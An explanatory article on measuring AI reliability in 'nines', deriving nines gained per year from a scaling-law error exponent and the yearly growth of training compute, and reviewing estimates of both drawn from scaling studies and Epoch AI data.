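# How many nines of AI reliability compute growth buys each year, and what a slowdown would do

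## What a nine is and how a yearly rate is calculated

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A web service that runs 99.9% of the time has three nines, and one with five nines (99.999%) is down for about 26 seconds a month. AI researchers have adopted this measure because a system that gets a task right nine times in ten makes a good demonstration, but anyone who wants to leave it unattended needs far fewer failures. On one common account, how quickly AI systems gain nines depends on how fast developers increase the computing power they use for training. A simple formula based on this account gives the number of nines gained per year.

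### Counting nines

The error rate is the share of attempts that fail on a fixed set of tasks. A nine is a tenfold reduction in that rate. The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the error rate, so an error rate of 0.001 is −log10(0.001) = 3 nines.

| Success rate | Error rate | Nines | Failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 10,000 |
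| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 4 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 |

Each row has a tenth as many failures as the row above, but the percentage rises by less each time. It gains 9 points from 90% to 99%, then 0.9 of a point, then 0.09. The number of nines can keep growing without limit even as the percentage levels off near 100%.

The number of nines can be a fraction. A success rate of 99.5% is 2.3 nines, and a success rate of 50% is 0.3. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on school mathematics problems generated from templates, taking the majority answer of 16 tries. On one template, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on its low reasoning setting, failed 0.0254% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time. An ordinary leaderboard would show a tie because both success rates are above 99.9%, but gpt-oss-20b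 has 3.6 nines and Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3.2.

Verifying a high number of nines takes many test runs. Kim and colleagues estimate that measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about 10 million runs with plain random sampling. Their own method focuses on inputs that tend to cause failures, and it needed up to 156 times fewer runs. It works because failures cluster. On one question template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from questions containing the fraction 2/7. Removing those questions from the test would eliminate roughly four in five failures without any change to the model.

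The number of nines depends on the system, the set of tasks, and what counts as one attempt. In *The March of Nines*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly puts human drivers at about one injury crash per million miles, or six nines per mile. Per ten-mile trip, the same drivers have five nines.

### Equal work per nine

The best-known claim about the pace of nines comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined the pre-training team of the AI developer Anthropic in May 2026. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress in self-driving is a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further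 nine, up to the fifth, takes as much work as the first.

His evidence is his own career. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, gave him a ride around Palo Alto that went perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. It then took about a decade to put driverless cars on the road in any number. In 2025 Karpathy still considered the job far from finished, because the fleets were small and supported by remote staff. He told Patel that during his five years at Tesla the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", though he did not know the exact figure. Taken at face value, that is 0.4 to 0.6 nines a year, but it rests on his recollection, not on error data. He limited the lesson to work where failure has serious consequences, such as driving or production software.

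Jason Gorman, quoted in *Can We Stop With the Uptime Percentages?* (Nielsen, 2026), applied the same rule to AI coding agents in August 2026, saying that going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Kelly is more guarded. In The Technium, he calls equal work per nine "workplace folklore" and reports that some technologists instead think each nine takes ten times the effort of the one before. Neither Kelly nor Karpathy cites measurements for either version.

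Even if the rule is right and every nine takes equal work, each takes equal time only while yearly effort stays the same. If a nine takes 1,000 engineer-years, a team of 200 engineers needs five years for each. A team of 400 needs two and a half years, and a team of 100 needs ten. The rival rule can also give a steady pace if effort grows. If every nine requires ten times the total effort of the last, and total effort doubles every year, a new nine arrives every 3.3 years. Predicting when nines will arrive therefore requires knowing how effort changes as well as how much work each nine takes.

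### From a power law to nines per year

For AI models, training compute is the kind of effort that people can count most easily. It is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Researchers usually relate it to error with a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor:

error = K × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, K is a constant that reflects how hard the tasks are, and α is the error exponent. A larger α means error falls faster as compute grows. With α = 0.15, doubling compute cuts the error rate by about 10%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 29%.

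*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this form. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and "loss" measures how badly a model predicts the next one. Experiments have found that loss above some floor falls as a power of compute, L = A × C^(−α), where A is a constant. Suppose an answer takes T tokens, the model must get every one right, and errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then e^(−LT). When LT is small, the error rate is close to LT, which equals A × T × C^(−α), the power law above with K = A × T.

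The approximation is good at the low error rates where nines are a useful measure. When LT is 0.1, the approximate error rate is 10% and the exact rate is 9.5%, and the gap shrinks as errors get rarer. The independence assumption is weaker, because a model can correct an earlier mistake or base a whole answer on it.

The rest is algebra. Taking base-10 logarithms of both sides and changing the sign gives the number of nines:

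nines = α × log10 C − log10 K

Now let compute grow by a factor g every year, from a starting value C0. After t years C = C0 × g^t, so log10 C = log10 C0 + t × log10 g. Put that into the line above and every term except one stays constant over time:

nines after t years = nines at the start + t × α × log10 g

The yearly rate is therefore

nines per year = α × log10 g

and the number of years per nine is its inverse, 1 / (α × log10 g). K has dropped out. Harder tasks start with fewer nines, but they gain nines at the same rate, provided they share the same α.

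Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.15 and compute grows fivefold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so a system gains 0.15 × 0.699, or about 0.105 nines a year, which is one nine every 9.5 years. A system that starts at 90% success has an error rate of 7.9% after one year and about 3% after five, and it reaches 99% success in the middle of the tenth year. Reaching 99.999% requires three more nines, which take another 29 years.

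Adding one nine of reliability takes 10^(1/α) times more compute, or about 4.6 million times for α = 0.15. Using the exponent from a well-known set of scaling experiments, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the compute. A nine is about three and a third halvings, so their estimate implies a similar figure of about 3 million times.

Under the power law, each nine requires millions of times more operations than the one before it, which departs sharply from Karpathy's rule and far exceeds the tenfold increase that Kelly reports. Nines arrive at a steady pace only because compute multiplies by the same factor every year. If the industry instead added the same absolute amount of compute each year, each nine would take vastly longer than the last.

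### What the calculation takes for granted

Four premises carry the result.

- The power law holds over the whole range, including error rates well below any that testers have measured. Irreducible error, the part that more compute cannot remove, would break it. If one answer in a thousand in the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will score about three nines and stop there.
- Researchers know α, and it does not change. The years per nine move in inverse proportion to it, so an α of 0.075 in the example would mean 19 years per nine, and 0.30 would mean under five.
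- Researchers know g, and it does not change. Misjudging g does less damage, because only its logarithm enters: tenfold growth a year instead of fivefold shortens the wait from 9.5 years to 6.7. But if compute stops growing, g is 1, its logarithm is zero and the nines stop coming.
- The tasks stay fixed.

C can stand for either training compute or effective compute, as long as g describes the growth of the same quantity. Fogelson and colleagues use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress (improvements in methods and data that let the same compute produce a better model).

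The premise that tasks stay fixed is the easiest to overlook, because users break it without noticing. Fogelson and colleagues use a simple model in which a task has a number of independent steps and succeeds only if every step does. If a programmer's AI agent fails on 1% of steps, ten-step jobs fail 9.6% of the time. With a better model that fails on 0.1% of steps, the same jobs fail 1.0% of the time, a gain of almost exactly one nine. But if the programmer then starts giving it hundred-step jobs, those fail 9.5% of the time, and anyone looking only at the failure log would see almost no progress. In the formula, K has risen because it includes the length of the task. With the worked example's inputs, the observed error rate stays level if tasks grow 27% longer each year.

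People move to harder work when models improve. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study of developers at 500 companies that used the coding tool Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026, when two much stronger models came out. Messages asking for simple work rose 22% and those asking for complex work rose 68%, though users took four to six weeks to become more ambitious. The study counted requests rather than failures, so it doesn't show how the shift affected error rates. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that its own model, Claude, succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

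The shift hides more when success falls steeply with length, and for office work the ten-step example probably overstates the effect. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. For tasks of a given length, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, while the length of task that models completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. If steps were independent, those two periods would be about equal, since halving the error rate per step doubles the length a system can manage. In the workers' ratings they differ by a factor of ten or more, because a task ten times as long lowered success by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. Users would have to double the length of their requests every 2.7 months to keep the failure rate level, and many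 offices seem unlikely to do that for long. However, people can also hand over work that is difficult in other ways, such as being riskier or less clearly specified.

Test designers shift the tasks as well. Kim and colleagues describe how developers move to a harder benchmark once models score near 100% on the current one. Published scores then drop to a range with few nines, if any, so high reliability is easier to measure on the old benchmark. They cite a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the field now treats as solved. After researchers corrected the faulty labels, frontier models such as OpenAI's o1 still failed on around 0.1% of questions, which is about three nines of reliability.

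## The error exponent: how much error falls when compute grows

In the formula for nines per year, α is the power at which the share of failed tasks falls as training compute rises. Researchers have mostly measured the power at which loss falls instead, because any unseen text can serve as a test and because loss improves smoothly even while a model still fails nearly every hard task. Anyone projecting reliability must either convert a loss exponent into an error exponent or find studies that fitted task errors directly. Candidate values for α range from about 0.35, at which each additional nine takes about 700 times more compute, to about 0.05, at which it takes 10^20 times more.

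### From loss to task error

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01. Conversely, a loss of L means a probability of e^(−L). The derivation by Fogelson and colleagues starts from this relation.

Loss has two parts, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes as

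L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that even a perfect model would have. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so such a model would often give the next word a probability well below 1. More compute can reduce only the rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, and only this part follows a power law. When a task has one right answer, there is little uncertainty, so Fogelson and colleagues treat L∞ as negligible and use L for the reducible loss alone. For an answer of T independent tokens that must all be right, this gives the error rate stated earlier, about LT, or A × T × C^(−α).

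The answer length T multiplies the error rate but doesn't change the exponent. With a reducible loss of 0.0005 per token, a 200-token answer fails 9.5% of the time and a 20-token answer fails 1.0% of the time. Increasing compute enough to halve that loss roughly halves both failure rates, to 4.9% and 0.5%.

Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues give a factor of roughly 90, based on the 2022 experiments behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Solving 2^(1/α) = 90 gives α = log 2 / log 90, or about 0.154.

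When errors are common, LT is no longer close to the error rate. If LT is 2, the model fails 86% of the time, and halving the loss only reduces that to 63%. The success rate therefore follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, as benchmark scores tend to. The power law for errors describes only the upper end of that curve.

### Where the derivation could go wrong

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the reliability of AI agents falls faster with task length than it would if step errors were independent, and concludes that errors on different steps are correlated. This correlation alters α only if it changes as models grow. If it makes long tasks fail three times as often at every level of compute, it triples K and leaves α unchanged.

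Self-correction could do that. Suppose a task fails only when the model makes a mistake and then misses it on review, and the chance of each falls as C^(−0.154). The error rate is the product of the two, so it falls as C^(−0.308), and each extra nine takes about 1,800 times more compute instead of 3 million times more. This is the favourable case, because a model that makes a mistake after misunderstanding something will often miss it on review for the same reason.

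The loss in the formula is also an average over all kinds of text, while success on a task may depend on only a few tokens. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used small models to predict how a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would do on 17 tasks. Using loss as an intermediate step, they predicted the average error rate to within 3% of its true value, but on single tasks they missed by as much as 82%. An exponent taken from loss may therefore hold for a broad mix of tasks and still be wrong for any one of them.

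Whether α stays constant as methods improve is less settled. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that better model designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. Gadre and colleagues also found no change in steepness when they trained models on far more text than is optimal for their size, as developers often do to make models cheaper to run. But Fogelson and colleagues cite later work in which much of the progress in algorithms helped more at larger scale, which amounts to a rise in α. An α measured on older methods could then be too low for current ones.

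### Why another reading needs a million times more compute

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a much bleaker number in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He reads values off the plots OpenAI published in 2020, where loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. The exponent printed on the plot is 0.050, so halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times more compute. Ord concludes that the scaling laws show poor but predictable returns, and that the industry's achievement is how quickly it has multiplied its resources.

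His arithmetic is correct, but it applies to total loss, which includes the floor. Gadre and colleagues fitted floors of 1.51 to 1.84, depending on the training data. With a floor in that range, a model with a total loss of 3 can never halve it to 1.5, however much compute is used. Its error rate on a task with clear answers could still halve many times, because that rate depends on how far the loss is above the floor.

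Subtracting a floor from the loss makes the slope steeper. With a floor of 1.7, the reducible loss in Ord's example falls from 4.3 to 1.3 over the same millionfold increase in compute, which gives an exponent of 0.087. This calculation is only illustrative because the floor comes from different text, but it suggests that the floor explains part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.154. Different data, training methods and ranges of compute presumably explain the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that slopes differ between experimental regimes and treats the law as a local fit.

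Ord also points out that the Chinchilla curve for total loss is not quite straight on logarithmic axes and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. But a loss floor, L∞, produces the same bend, because total loss flattens as it nears the floor even while the reducible part keeps falling at a constant rate.

### Converting exponents in model size or data

Many studies vary the number of parameters or the amount of training data and report an exponent in that quantity. These exponents look better than they are, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, and a developer has to pay for both. If loss falls with exponent a in parameters and b in data, halving it takes 2^(1/a) times more parameters and 2^(1/b) times more data. Compute must rise by the product, so

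1/α = 1/a + 1/b

Gadre and colleagues derive the same rule in the form α = ab/(a + b). When a and b are equal, α, the exponent in compute, is half of either. The 2020 plots allow a rough check. Forethought's essay gives 1/a as 13 and 1/b as 11, so the rule predicts that 1/α is 24 and α is 0.042, not far from the fitted 0.050.

Hestness and colleagues reported exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 in training data, across translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. They expected the required model size to grow as data to a power between 0.5 and 1, so compute grows as data to a power between 1.5 and 2. The corresponding exponents in compute are 0.035 to 0.23. Some of these figures describe loss, but the one for German-to-English translation describes an error rate, the share of wrong tokens. That rate fell with an exponent of 0.128 in data, or 0.064 to 0.085 in compute.

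### Exponents fitted to task errors

Direct fits avoid the detour through loss. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They found that

−log(success rate) = A / C^α

described the results well, with its own A and α for each benchmark. This is the equation that Fogelson and colleagues derive, with T folded into A. After fitting the law to smaller models, Krajewski and colleagues predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute and missed by 2 percentage points on average. When they predicted loss first and then turned it into a score, they missed by about three times as much as with the direct law, because the errors of the two steps compounded. So the form of the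 derivation has good support, while an α carried over from loss is less safe. A miss of 2 points is also small at 70% success but twice the whole error rate at 99%.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the exponent for Pythia, a family of openly published research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Training compute spanned about five orders of magnitude, and α was 0.121 with one attempt per problem. The same fit includes a floor of about 2 in −log(success rate), which would cap success at e^(−2), or 14%, for any amount of compute. Frontier models now solve nearly all of these problems, so the task itself doesn't impose this cap, and an exponent fitted together with it deserves limited trust. The estimates also stabilized only once the fit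 included models within about two orders of magnitude of the largest model's compute, whereas gaining a single nine at α = 0.154 takes more than six orders of magnitude.

The steepest direct measurement comes from *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, November 2026), which trained image generators from scratch to solve problems printed on a canvas, such as long multiplication, by drawing each intermediate step as a new picture. A step failed if any character in it was wrong. On text tasks, the failure rate fell from 17.4% with 7.6 million parameters to 3.7% with 458 million, with an exponent of 0.36 in model size. A scaling law fitted to the models of up to 130 million parameters predicted the largest model's failure rate to within 2%. For tracing a curve through a tangle of others, the exponent was 0.34 and the prediction was off by 8%.

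Every model in that study trained for the same number of steps, so compute grew roughly in proportion to parameters, and the exponent for compute is almost the same as for parameters. This might not hold with further scaling. If larger models also needed more data, with the same exponent, α would drop to about 0.18. The models also trained on an unlimited supply of new problems of exactly the kind in the test, which few real jobs can provide.

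| Source | What fell | Range of models | α in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Wrong tokens in translation | Up to 4.5 million training sentences | 0.064–0.085, converted |
| Gadre and colleagues | Reducible loss | 11 to 411 million parameters, checked at 6.9 billion | 0.121–0.136 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | −log(success rate) on mathematics problems, one attempt | 14 million to 12 billion parameters | 0.121, with a floor |
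| Chu and colleagues | Wrong steps in text tasks | 7.6 to 458 million parameters | about 0.36 |
| Chu and colleagues | Wrong steps in curve tracing | 7.6 to 458 million parameters | about 0.34 |

### How irreducible error bends the line

So far a falling error rate has been free to approach zero. If some failures are beyond the reach of compute, the law becomes

error = floor + K × C^(−α)

Suppose a model fails 10% of the questions on a test, and the answer key is wrong on 0.5% of the questions. At α = 0.154, each 3.1-millionfold increase in compute removes 90% of the remaining avoidable errors, meaning those not caused by the answer key.

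| Increase in compute | Error with no floor | Nines | Error with a 0.5% floor | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| One nine's worth | 1% | 2 | 1.45% | 1.84 |
| Two nines' worth | 0.1% | 3 | 0.595% | 2.23 |
| Three nines' worth | 0.01% | 4 | 0.5095% | 2.29 |
| Unlimited | 0% | no limit | 0.5% | 2.30 |

With an error floor of 0.5%, no amount of compute reaches three nines. The floor also distorts measurements well before progress stops, because the measured exponent is α multiplied by the avoidable share of errors. At a total error of 1%, half the errors are avoidable, so the measured exponent is 0.077 even though avoidable errors are still falling with an exponent of 0.154. Conversely, a fit that assumes too high a floor overstates how steeply the remaining errors fall.

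Researchers disagree on whether to include a floor. Krajewski and colleagues leave it out of their main law, reasoning that a perfect model would score 100%, but offer a second version with a floor for benchmarks that have mislabelled or ambiguous questions. Gadre and colleagues' law has a floor because it predicts average error from total loss, which has a floor of its own. At their fitted loss floors, the law gives an error rate of 19% to 26% with unlimited compute, which is less than one nine. They fitted the law to models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, so this limit is a long extrapolation.

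An error floor caused by a faulty answer key disappears when someone corrects the key. A floor caused by unclear instructions or missing information is harder to remove, because the fault is in the request. These problems are probably more common in real work than in school mathematics.

### Why repetition does not rescue the exponent

In other branches of computing, error can fall exponentially with computation, so each extra nine takes a fixed amount of additional computation. For example, if a randomised algorithm gives the right answer two times in three on every input, taking the majority answer from k independent runs reduces the chance of error to at most (8/9)^(k/2). Each extra nine then takes about 39 more runs, and 200 runs are enough for five nines. Error-correcting codes achieve something similar for noisy communication lines. Under a power law, each extra nine instead multiplies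 the computation required by a fixed factor.

Voting works that well only if the runs fail independently and the right answer is the most likely one on every input. Language models do not meet the second condition. They usually get some questions wrong, and on those questions more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The failures that Kim and colleagues traced to the fraction 2/7, for example, survived a majority vote.

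Error can fall faster with compute when a reliable checker is available. Schaeffer and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any one of many attempts was right. The fitted floor vanished at around 100 attempts, and the exponent rose from 0.121 to 0.375 at 10,000 attempts. To get this reliability in practice, a user needs a way to recognise the right attempt, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests. Even then, error still falls as a power of training compute.

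### A low, a middle and a high value

| | α | Source | Compute to halve the error | Compute for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | OpenAI's 2020 plots, as read in Forethought's essay | 1 million times | 10^20 times |
| Middle | 0.154 | Fogelson and colleagues, from the Chinchilla experiments | 90 times | 3.1 million times |
| High | 0.35 | Chu and colleagues, between their two fits | 7 times | 720 times |

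The middle value has the best support. It describes the right part of the loss, and Gadre and colleagues found close but somewhat lower exponents, 0.121 to 0.136, on three other sets of training data. The low value describes total loss and is probably too pessimistic for most tasks, though the translation error rates converted above give exponents within a few hundredths of it. The high value is what small models can achieve on narrow tasks with unlimited practice material. It could also apply to a general model that catches many of its own mistakes, since self-correction in the favourable case would raise the exponent from 0.154 to 0.308.

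All three are extrapolations. Going from 90% to 99.99% success takes three nines, but the text-task errors that Chu and colleagues measured fell by only two thirds of a nine from the smallest model to the largest.

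## The growth factor: how fast training compute is rising

The other input to the formula is g, the multiple by which training compute rises in a year. Current figures for "compute growth" range from about 2.5 to 5, mostly because they describe different things. The formula uses the logarithm of g, which is 0.398 for 2.5 and 0.699 for 5. A forecaster who uses the growth of chip sales (2.5) instead of the growth of training runs (5) will therefore project 43% fewer nines a year.

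### Runs, companies, the world and chip sales

Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres.

The growth factor g is how many times larger the compute in the largest single training runs becomes each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. That is about 10,000-fold in total among the top five models. Other samples give similar rates. For all notable AI models since 2010, Epoch AI finds 4.7-fold growth a year, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2.

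A company's total compute covers all the chips it uses to train models, run experiments and answer users. The best evidence is on OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this power into H100-equivalents, which express a fleet's peak speed in multiples of the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI went from about 103,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents in two years, roughly quadrupling each year. Its compute grew faster than its power capacity, which about tripled each year, because newer chips do more work per watt.

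The growth rate is less certain than the totals suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also estimates OpenAI's fleet from its reported cloud spending. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, but the spending method gives a larger fleet a year earlier. It therefore implies growth of about 3.2-fold during 2025, compared with about 4.5-fold by the other method. Anthropic's central estimates imply 5.7-fold growth in 2025, but the estimates for both the start and end of the year have wide ranges. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

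The world's compute stock is all the AI chips in use, weighted by their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it roughly tripled in 2025, to about 16 million H100-equivalents. That total assumes chips come into use one quarter after they are sold. If the delay is two quarters, the total is 12 million.

Chip sales add to this stock. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. An older figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is higher because it includes the surge of 2023.

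| Quantity | Growth a year | Period | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model training runs | 5-fold | Since 2020 | 90% interval of 4 to 6; little disclosure after early 2025 |
| One company's total compute (OpenAI) | About 4-fold | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 3.2 or 4.5 in 2025, depending on the method |
| World compute stock | About 3-fold | 2025 | Delay between sale and use |
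| Computing power sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 | Possible further slowdown |

The world's stock of compute can grow faster than chip sales, but only for a while. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and buys 200 more in a year, and sales then grow 2.5-fold annually. The stock triples to 300 in the first year. It grows 2.7-fold to 800 in the second, when sales are 500 units, and 2.6-fold to 2,050 in the third, when sales are 1,250. If chip sales keep growing at their present pace, growth in the stock should therefore settle near 2.5-fold a year.

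### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The growth factors of these four quantities therefore multiply, and the logarithms of those factors add.

Epoch AI measured the first three for 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute at its release.

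| Factor | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 0.228 |
| Length of run | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 0.185 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 0.149 |
| All three multiplied | 3.65-fold | | 0.562 |

Dividing each factor's logarithm by the total gives its share of the growth. More chips account for about 40%, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. Adding the percentage increases instead (69, 53 and 41) would give 2.6-fold growth, which is far too low.

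The product of 3.65 is lower than the 4.17-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly in the same group of models. Developers disclose different details for different models, so each row of the table describes a slightly different sample. For models with all three details, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. The share of peak speed that chips reached may also have grown, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had data on this.

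Hardware accounts for a larger share of the fivefold growth a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year over that period, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Dividing 5 by 1.4 leaves about 3.6-fold growth a year for hardware. If chip speed kept rising 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips must have grown about 2.5-fold a year, accounting for nearly 60% of the growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also attributes most of the growth to larger machines, and reports that by 2025 the largest had more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

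But this split doesn't fit all the evidence. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in the computing power behind frontier runs at only about 2.4-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.4 for longer runs gives 3.4-fold growth in compute, well short of fivefold. Gaps in disclosure probably explain some of the difference, since far more models have a compute estimate than a known chip count and run length. The causes of the growth are therefore less certain than the total.

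Compute can also be split into the money spent on a run and the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation. The product of the two is 5.2, close to the measured 5. By this estimate, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and more compute per dollar for the rest.

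Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 49% a year may therefore depend partly on when the measurement began and ended. Epoch AI earlier estimated 35% a year, with an interval of 25% to 47%.

### How researchers estimate training compute

Developers sometimes publish a model's training compute. When they don't, outsiders can estimate it from the model's design, its training hardware or, as a last resort, its test scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes all three methods.

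With a known design, the usual rule is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, for a total of six. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models use only part of their network for each token, in which case only the parameters in use count.

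The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved, which is typically 30% to 50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that training its ImageGPT model took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. If the chip achieved 30% of its peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, the training took about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

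If a developer discloses neither a model's design nor its hardware, researchers can estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular. Using them to measure α on current frontier models would be circular too.

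Epoch AI expects a training-compute estimate it labels "confident" to be within a factor of 3 of the truth with 90% probability. At the same probability, the factor is 10 for a "likely" estimate and 31 for a "speculative" one. Its figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

Growth rates are more reliable than single estimates of training compute. If every estimate were three times too high, the growth rate would be unchanged. An error in only the first or last estimate would change it. Suppose the last estimate in a five-year series were wrong by up to a factor of 3 and the first were correct. If the calculated growth rate were 5x per year, the true rate could be anywhere from 4.0x to 6.2x. For an error of up to a factor of 10, the range would be 3.2x to 7.9x. Fitting a trend to many models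 reduces the effect of such errors, provided that they aren't all in the same direction.

Developers are disclosing less, and in May 2026 Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. In an edition of its model list that runs to September 2025, most of the entries after February are models that anyone can download, and only one used more than 10^26 FLOP. The fivefold rate is therefore well documented up to the first half of 2025 but largely an extrapolation since then.

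Indirect evidence suggests that growth has continued at close to that rate. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs used the full capacity of the largest sites and kept getting 1.4 times longer each year, their compute would have grown about 4.6-fold a year. The fourfold growth in OpenAI's total compute also suggests a rate in the lower half of the 4-to-6 range. Neither figure shows how much of the hardware any one run used.

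### The largest known run

The largest training run with a public compute estimate was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
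| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute rose about 1,600-fold in just over five years, or 4.2-fold a year. This rate is below fivefold partly because GPT-3 was an outlier, with nearly three times the compute of any earlier model on the list. A trend through the top five models depends less on one unusual starting point.

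Grok 4 is almost certainly no longer the largest training run. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run of December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4. The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running for 90 days at 30% of peak speed, it could perform about 7 × 10^27 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or roughly half as many in the more precise 16-bit format. It is not publicly known whether any developer has devoted that much hardware to one model.

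### Which compute to count

Until about 2024, nearly all of a model's training compute went to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now add more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. An early example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from its V3 model. Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 for R1 including its base, so the additional training added about 18% to V3's compute. The percentage is probably higher for current frontier models, but leading developers seldom publish it.

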